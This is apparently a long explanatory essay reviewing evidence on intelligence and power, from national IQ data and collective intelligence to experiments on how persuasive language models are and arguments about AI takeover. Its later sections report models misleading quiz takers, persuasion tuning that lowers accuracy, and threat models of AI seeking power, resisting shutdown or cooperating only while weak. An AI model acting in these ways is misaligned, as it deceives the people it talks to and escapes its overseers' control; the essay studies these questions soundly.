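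Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2015) remarks that the book doesn't ask many follow-up questions, and an obvious one is whether the national scores are accurate. Many studies of this kind have used figures collected by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who promoted theories of racial difference, and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. In their 2002 collection, they had test results for 81 countries and guessed the scores of about a hundred more from those of similar or neighbouring countries. Some of the test results came from small or unrepresentative samples. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa, they put the average at about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. If each point predicts 6% more income, an error of 12 points would double or halve a country's predicted income.

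Random errors would usually make a correlation look weaker, so bad data can't be the whole explanation unless the errors tend to give poor countries low scores. International school tests have better samples, and the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann have found that countries with higher scores in maths and science also tend to have faster economic growth. The correlation is probably real, but its cause is still unclear.

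Wealth can raise test scores, because richer countries can afford better food, more schooling and treatment for childhood diseases. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. If wealth raises scores and higher scores also raise wealth, comparing countries at a single point in time will overstate the effect of scores on wealth.

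Institutions are another likely cause of both. North and South Korea shared a language and history until 1945, and income per person in the South is now more than twenty times as high. No plausible difference in intelligence could have caused that. China's growth since the late 1970s has also been too fast to come from changes in people's ability, and it followed changes in economic policy. Jones could reply that clever populations tend to choose better institutions, so adjusting for institutions removes part of the benefit of intelligence. But the Korean border came from a war and a deal between foreign powers, not from how well either half could reason.

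The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. According to a post on Econlib, IQ predicts job performance much better than it predicts income, possibly because norms of fairness compress pay within a country, so that the best workers earn less than they produce and the worst earn more. Nothing similar compresses incomes between countries. If an extra IQ point makes a worker 2% more productive, for example, the effect of IQ is three times as large for countries as for individuals, rather than six times.

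The laboratory results are much better evidence for Jones's idea than the national averages are, because the researchers controlled who played with whom. They make it plausible that some of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. They don't support any particular figure for countries, including 6%. Even if that figure were right, it would measure prosperity rather than power over others. Switzerland, for example, is far richer per person than China but has much less influence over its neighbours.

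### Henrich on accumulated knowledge

The case for groups seems strongest when we compare humans with other animals. Like AI Impacts, Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who helped develop the theory of prestige, attributes human dominance mainly to accumulated knowledge rather than individual brainpower. In one of his examples, a US Navy party led by Isaac Strain got lost in the Darién jungle in Panama in 1854. The men were motivated, cooperative and at first well supplied, but they couldn't work out how to feed themselves in a forest where local people had lived for generations.

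Even local people can lose knowledge that they can't easily replace. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit population in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents and badly needed kayaks, but they relearned these skills only when other Inuit arrived some forty years later.

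Henrich illustrates the argument with two imaginary peoples. The Geniuses are clever but unsociable. Each has a 10% chance of making some invention alone, and only one friend to learn it from. The Butterflies have just a 0.1% chance of inventing it, but each has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. Let *a* be the chance of inventing it, *k* the number of friends, *s* the chance of learning from a friend who has it, and *p* the share of people who end up with it. That share settles where

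*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)[1 − (1 − *sp*)^*k*]

The last term is the chance of learning from at least one friend. The value of *p* is 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies, although the Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing.

The usual reply is that learning from others also takes intelligence, and the same formula shows how much this could matter. If the Butterflies succeed in learning from each friend only 5% of the time, just 0.2% of them end up with the invention. For it to spread widely, each person who has it must pass it on to at least one other on average, which requires a success rate of about 10% with ten friends. A chimpanzee might have plenty of companions and still learn from them too rarely to reach that rate.

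Researchers disagree about how much understanding the learner needs. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a much-discussed test in which people move weights along a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person passes their results to the next in a chain of five. When Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) ran such chains, the wheels got faster but people's understanding of why did not improve. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, copying whatever works best can be enough, and experiments have found that technology improves more in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected.

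Other researchers think technology can keep improving only if people reason about how things work. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a brain-imaging study, reports that brain areas associated with reasoning about tools are active when people watch someone else make one. Watching therefore probably involves more than memorising movements, although activity in a brain area doesn't prove that the task depends on it. The wheel is also an easy case for copying, because it has only four weights and anyone can see how fast it goes. Someone copying a recipe for a medicine that takes weeks to work would have much more trouble telling which steps matter.

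Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, offers a more convincing account, in which know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. Knowledge is worth more to people who can pass it on in words, and it makes a good gift because the giver keeps it. Pinker describes how Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon catch armadillos, which live in long burrows with several exits. They fill the burrow with smoke from burning old termite nests, block the other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after several useless holes, one hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it, and the others dug where they heard the knot. The hunters had learned some of this method from earlier generations and improvised some of it.

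Pinker also explains why the combination gives humans so much power over other species. People can invent a new trap or poison within a lifetime, while their prey can evolve a defence only over many generations. Human groups don't keep that advantage over one another for long, because a rival group can copy the weapon.

### Do teams have an intelligence of their own?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, about as much as general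 intelligence does in tests of individuals.

A group's collective intelligence predicted how well it then played draughts against a computer (*r* = 0.52), while its members' average IQ did not clearly do so (0.18). Across both studies, collective intelligence correlated only weakly with members' average IQ (0.15) and highest IQ (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). It was also higher in groups with more women, largely because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

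These famous results give less reason to dismiss individual intelligence than many readers assumed. In the first study's 40 groups, the correlation between average IQ and collective intelligence was 0.19, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. The average IQs of randomly formed groups also vary much less than individual IQs, which makes any effect of IQ harder to see. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of groups of three have one of about 8.7.

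Later researchers have disagreed about whether the factor exists. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. They found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor every time they tried, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, argued that collective intelligence is mostly the intelligence of the members. In their data, average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

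Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, replied with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups, and again found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted it best, followed by the members' individual skill, which Carnegie Mellon University describes as about half as important. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that these researchers, who include Woolley, used only their own studies and left out most of those that disagreed. When Rowe's team tested 29 groups of Australian students, two factors fitted the results better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, move some way towards this view by dividing collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning, with a general factor above them. They report the same totals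 of 22 studies and 1,356 groups as the 2021 paper, so theirs is probably a new analysis of the same data and not an independent test.

The members' own intelligence does seem to help a team. Rowe and colleagues calculate from three older reviews that average IQ and group performance have a correlation of 0.28. Their own estimate was only 0.06, but it came from five samples, and they warn against relying on it. They cite a correlation of 0.65 between intelligence and individual job performance. That number includes corrections for measurement error that the team figure probably lacks, so the real gap is smaller. Still, there is no sign in research on teams that intelligence matters *more* for groups than for individuals. Most of these teams were strangers who worked together for an hour or two, so they had little time to build trust or shared knowledge.

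### Who captures the gains

A group can become rich or strong without its cleverest members getting much of the benefit. In the mixed sessions at Warwick, high scorers earned more at first, but by the end low scorers were earning similar amounts. Proto and colleagues take this as a sign that the cleverer students did not profit at the others' expense. The rules made that difficult, because a player who tried to get more than 48 points per round would soon lose the partner's cooperation.

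People may cooperate less when they know who is clever. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because high scorers trusted less able partners less. The researchers also used a game in which players earn something only if they coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. A fair solution is to take turns. When the outcomes were not very unequal, high scorers who knew they were cleverer tried to force the one they preferred, and players coordinated less.

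Outside the laboratory, people's shares depend heavily on what each could do without the others. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, each side gets what it could earn alone plus half of what they gain by working together. Suppose an engineer could earn 10 alone, a factory owner could earn 40, and together they could earn 100. They gain 50 by cooperating, so the engineer gets 35 and the owner 65. If ten equally good engineers want the job, the owner can make them compete until the pay falls to about 10. If several identical owners need the only engineer who can do the work, her pay rises to about 60, even though her intelligence is the same in all three cases.

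Ideas are hard to keep scarce because other people can copy them. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. An inventor who wants a larger share has to keep the idea secret or get a patent, and a patent is worth something only if a court will enforce it.

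## How far AI systems persuade people and win their trust

People usually have to persuade others to get a patent, a loan or a vote. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can now argue a case with anyone willing to read their messages. In 2023 Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang pooled 121 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found AI and human communicators about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. In more recent experiments, with better models and stronger human opponents, AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in written conversation.

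### Against human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without it (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human debaters. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

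Those debaters earned nothing extra for changing anyone's mind, but in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success and 888 quiz takers for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader had to argue for the right one on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong one, while the figures for human persuaders were 78% and 62%. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that the researchers tested later, clearly beat the human persuaders only at misleading people.

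*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against much stronger human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

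| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached by practising against the AI and looking at what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then did slightly better, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

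The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The lead therefore seems to have come from writing more rather than better sentences. The rules may also have exaggerated the lead, because people couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

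The researchers think the number of factual claims matters most. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. But the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and still matched the limited AI. They must have had some other strength, perhaps a better sense of which point would matter to the listener.

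### Votes, petitions and donations

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. According to Science in Poland, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of adverts in the two previous presidential elections. The effect in Canada was nearly three times as large as in the US, possibly because Americans already had firm opinions about Donald Trump.

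The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after people talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence.

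People don't always do what they say in surveys, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

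The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Telling a model to focus on facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it raised petition signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Letting the model combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when they would act, raised signing by 23.7 points. The AI shifted opinions most among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing most among those who already did. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on opinion and signing was 0.05, but with so few versions the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

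AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last experiment against experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. A pound is little to give up, so the result may not carry over to a monthly donation.

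### Do more capable models persuade better?

If general ability brings influence, more capable models should be more persuasive even without special training in persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured a model's size by the computation its developers used to train it on text. They compared the effect of size with those of later training, instructions and personal information.

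| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation, with the same later training | 1.8 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

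The researchers trained another model on past conversations to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change someone's mind most. With this help, a small model that can run on a laptop was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

Large differences in model size do affect persuasion. Among the models that the researchers trained in the same way, the largest had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At 1.8 points for each tenfold increase, that comes to a gain of nearly 7 points. But the computation required rises steeply with each further gain. Across all the models, the average gain was 1.6 points per tenfold increase, so matching the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much computation.

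Later training can also make a model better at reasoning, so its effect on persuasion doesn't show that persuasion depends more on training than on intelligence. OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and the newer one may have been more persuasive partly because it was more capable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between models' general capability and their success at persuading people on nine controversial topics, but this correlation can't show which part of capability matters.

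Newer models do seem to be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with four other models in August 2025. On an immigration question, the models raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. The comparison favours the chatbots, though, because they wrote about 600 words to each person and could answer objections.

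In Chen and colleagues' experiment, more intelligent models were not always more persuasive. xAI's Grok 4 had recently scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a very difficult exam, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models on immigration. The differences were small, however, with persuasive effects ranging from about 19 points for Grok 4 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 4. Telling models to use information had mixed results, and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

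The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is weaker than people's fears suggest. GPT-4 seemed to benefit from personal details in Salvi and colleagues' debates, but there were only 150 debates of each kind. The 2025 study of 19 models found an average gain from personalisation of less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. Six facts about a person may not help much, but a system with access to years of someone's private messages might do better.

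### What happens to accuracy

Models often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Picking the most persuasive replies also made the open models less accurate, but only by about 2 percentage points.

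The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average. It would make about 22 claims per conversation. Six or seven of these (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing evidence presumably runs out of solid facts and turns to weaker ones. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were more accurate, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make more false claims.

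Errors may also be more common on one political side. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries in the election experiments, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. In the experiments against human experts, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

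### Why the effects may shrink outside experiments

Most of these shifts fade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month. The researchers who tested AI against debaters and canvassers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

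The participants were also paid for their attention. In a real campaign, the number of people who listen can matter more than how strongly each of them is persuaded. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to have a conversation that shifts their votes by 5 percentage points, and a third of the shift lasts until election day. The result moves by 0.02 × 5 × ⅓, or about 0.03 points. An advert with a tenth of the effect would move the result three times as far if it reached 60% of voters and faded at the same rate.

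Each person in these experiments talked to a single advocate, but voters in a real campaign hear from both sides and might talk to a rival's chatbot the next day. If both sides have equally good AI, much of the effect should cancel out, just as equally able people competing for rank gain no advantage over each other.

However, hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week and sometimes ask them about politics. A campaign has to win these people's attention, but the company that runs the chatbot already has it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. The company would then be using the AI to exercise its own power.

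It is also unclear whether the effects of many conversations would add up or whether people would grow tired of the AI. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. Strangers are also easier to beat at persuasion than friends or family doctors, whose advice people may already trust.

### When people trust a machine

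People can change their minds after a good argument without trusting whoever made it. Research on advice from computers has found both excessive distrust and a willingness to defer. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found what they called algorithm aversion: people who had watched a forecasting formula make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite when people had not seen mistakes. Participants estimating things like a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from a person. Professional forecasters, who had more confidence in their own judgement, relied less on algorithmic advice.

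The quiz experiment fits the idea that people quickly stop trusting machines. After Claude argued for a wrong answer while the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, people followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The figure hardly changed when the persuader was human. But Liu and colleagues had told the quiz takers only that their partner might be a person or an AI, so they may have been reacting to a recognisable style of argument rather than to the fact that it came from a machine.

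Telling people they are dealing with an AI seems to do little to protect them from its arguments. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds, and an earlier study found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought it was human. They may have found it less embarrassing to lose to a machine, or guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

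Labelling a message as AI-generated could plausibly leave its argument as convincing as before while still lowering people's opinion of the campaign behind it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and UK imagined a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. They judged the chatbot more harshly, but they were reacting to a description and might be more forgiving of an actual conversation that was polite and helpful.

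### Confidence without a face

Confident wording might also explain some of AI's influence. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did. They estimated that this accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead, though the effect may come from other features of its style that go along with such words. But in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for confident language didn't reduce its lead. Strong wording may matter more in a quiz, where the listener just wants to know the answer, than in an argument about policy.

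People can become more careful when an AI hedges. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from an AI search tool. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the tool less often and got more questions right. Hedging helps most when it appears only on the doubtful answers, because people can then use the model's tone to decide what to check.

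Trivers's theory depends on liars giving themselves away. A chatbot has no face and can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so believing its own claims would do little to help it convince a listener. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders was 10 points when both argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 when both argued for the right one, which is roughly what we would expect if lying were easier for AI than for people.

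That comparison exaggerates the difference, because people already followed truthful human persuaders 85% of the time, which left little room for Claude to do better. Claude's odds of being followed were 54% higher than the human persuaders' for wrong answers and 36% higher for right ones. The human persuaders also typed their messages, so the experiment can't show how much of a liar's usual disadvantage comes from the face and voice.

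The evolutionary part of the theory may still apply to AI. Developers who reward a model for changing minds create a pressure similar to natural selection. In the 2025 experiments, picking the most persuasive replies made the open models slightly less accurate, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. A model can therefore come to mislead people without intending to deceive them, and without anything we need to call self-deception.

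### What using AI does to a person's standing

AI can help someone write a better report and still lower their colleagues' opinion of them. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025) tested this in four experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got other kinds of help or none. In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI themselves tended to avoid candidates who used it every day, while managers who used it often tended to prefer them. Participants also judged AI users less harshly when AI was clearly useful for the job.

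A well-written report is a weaker signal of ability if a chatbot may have written it, as with the application letters on Freelancer.com. The penalty may fade as more managers use AI, and some of it may be prejudice rather than a sensible inference.

For now, people have a reason to hide the help they get from AI. Participants in the same research expected colleagues to judge them for using it, and were less willing to tell a manager they had used AI than that they had used other tools. When people don't disclose it, an AI system can influence a company's decisions without anyone else knowing, and the person who used it gets the credit.

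## Whether more intelligent AI would gain power over people

An AI system that drafts a manager's decisions has some influence, but the manager keeps the job, the salary and the right to stop using the system. Many people who worry about advanced AI think a system much more intelligent than humans would not stay subordinate for long. Others think it would, because intelligence alone gives a system neither a wish for power nor the means to get it.

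### Why intelligence might be enough

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* depends on an AI having particular skills. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of the book, lists the six that Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing and social manipulation bear most directly on power over people. A system that could plan far ahead against opposition and manipulate people and organisations wouldn't need to start with money or an army, because it could persuade people who had them to help.

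Bostrom thinks a system might reach that level quickly by improving itself. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall replies that improvements may get harder to find. Suppose a system starts at 1 on some scale of intelligence and at first gains 0.1 a year. After 50 years it will reach about 148 if improvements stay equally hard to find, but only 6 if the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence. Benthall also argues that a system can't get much better at predicting the world just by rewriting its program. Rewriting can't make its calculations more than perfectly accurate or faster than its hardware allows, and new data has to come from outside.

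Those limits are real, but nobody knows how far today's systems are from them, and AI companies keep supplying more hardware and data. AI also helps to build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. But even very fast growth in intelligence wouldn't by itself give AI power. Bostrom also assumes that a large enough lead in intelligence would bring the technological lead needed for world domination. Benthall accepts this for the sake of argument, but most critics who start from human society don't.

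Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, think people underrate intelligence because films portray clever characters as nerds who are bad at romance. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they illustrate its power with chess. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people, so skill can make up for a lack of resources. If one of his moves looks like a blunder to a weaker player, that player has probably missed something. They call Carlsen "efficient" relative to such a player, meaning that he may make mistakes but the player can't predict what they will be. Stock prices are similar, since a price may turn out to be wrong but few investors can tell whether it is too high or too low.

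So we shouldn't rely on a superintelligent AI to make a blunder that we can already see. This is a good warning against any plan that depends on outwitting the AI, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would win. The stock market is also very hard to outguess, and it doesn't rule anybody. In chess, skill can make up for a missing rook, but nobody can win with only a king. A new AI system starts without property, votes or legal rights, and the comparison with chess can't show whether this is more like losing a rook or losing every piece except the king.

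The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has a more careful argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids the circular definition by using "intelligence" for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and not for success at reaching goals. He then considers six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand how power over people would affect those plans.
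2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, of more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

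Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps would happen at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The combined chance can be low even if every step is likely. For example, if each of six steps has a 60% chance, given the ones before, there is about a 5% chance that all six happen.

The fifth step requires intelligence to lead to power over everyone. Carlsmith doesn't think the comparison between humans and other apes proves that it would. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people have a good deal of control over how they build AI. He still worries because an intelligent opponent may try to spread, whereas nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, does not.

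### Would an AI want power?

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun think people imagine such an opponent because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, they argue that natural selection gave our ancestors this drive, and that intelligence was only a means of satisfying it, as horns are for other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains the difference. In their view, AI systems did not evolve under natural selection and so have no reason to share the drive to dominate.

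This is a good argument against expecting AI to *enjoy* dominating people. But an agent can also seek power because power is useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to protect itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Zador and LeCun say intelligence will serve whatever goals people set, but many goals are easier to reach with more money, information or control.

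*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) works out how much this reply can prove. The paper considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so that it is equally likely to prefer any outcome to any other. Suppose one choice leaves the agent nine possible outcomes to pick from, and another leaves it a single different outcome. There is a 90% chance that its favourite of the ten is among the nine, so it will probably make the choice that leaves more options.

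Often, however, neither choice gives more power in this sense. A medical degree and a law degree each open some careers and close others, and we can't predict which one a student will take unless we know what the student wants. Tarsney proves that no suitable definition of power can rank every pair of options, so we often can't predict anything from the claim that agents seek power. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Another philosopher, Gallow (2024), accepts that some things are useful for most goals but doubts that power is one of them.

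An agent may also be better off not seeking power, even if having it would help. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on the case for AI catastrophe, uses her own wish for romance as an example. Ruling the universe might help her a little, but trying to take it over would be a ridiculous way to get a date. Suppose an agent values getting everything it wants at 1 and a failed attempt to seize power at 0, and expects to get 0.7 by working with people. It should attempt to seize power only if the chance of success is above 70%.

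A weak agent therefore has a good reason to cooperate even if it cares only about its own goal. It might act differently once it became more capable, so its good behaviour while weak is only limited evidence of what it would do later. People can reduce the temptation to stop cooperating by making cooperation more rewarding, and Grace's objection is strongest where they do.

### Authority, trust and automated firms

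Patel accepts that an AI could want power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on specific, valuable tasks such as coding, and in Patel's view skill at these tasks has little to do with power. Games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel therefore thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism than one AI is to outthink the world. Similarly, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

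One reader replied to Patel that people need one another because each has only some of the necessary skills. A great physicist may be bad at dealing with people, and a politician may not know what physics makes possible. An AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills, and thousands of copies of it could work towards the same goal.

That reply addresses skill better than legitimacy. A thousand brilliant copies couldn't sign a law or command a regiment unless people accepted their authority. LeCun has compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss and mostly don't want the job. But a capable subordinate can build up authority gradually. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, a post that looked administrative, and used his control over appointments to fill the party with people who depended on him.

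If Patel is right about automated firms, human shareholders will control those firms as long as they can understand what the managers are doing and replace them. Grace points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover would also apply to corporations, since they pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. Carlsmith replies that today's corporations are restrained by the limits and values of the people in them, and that a firm run entirely by machines would lack these restraints.

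### One clever machine among eight billion people

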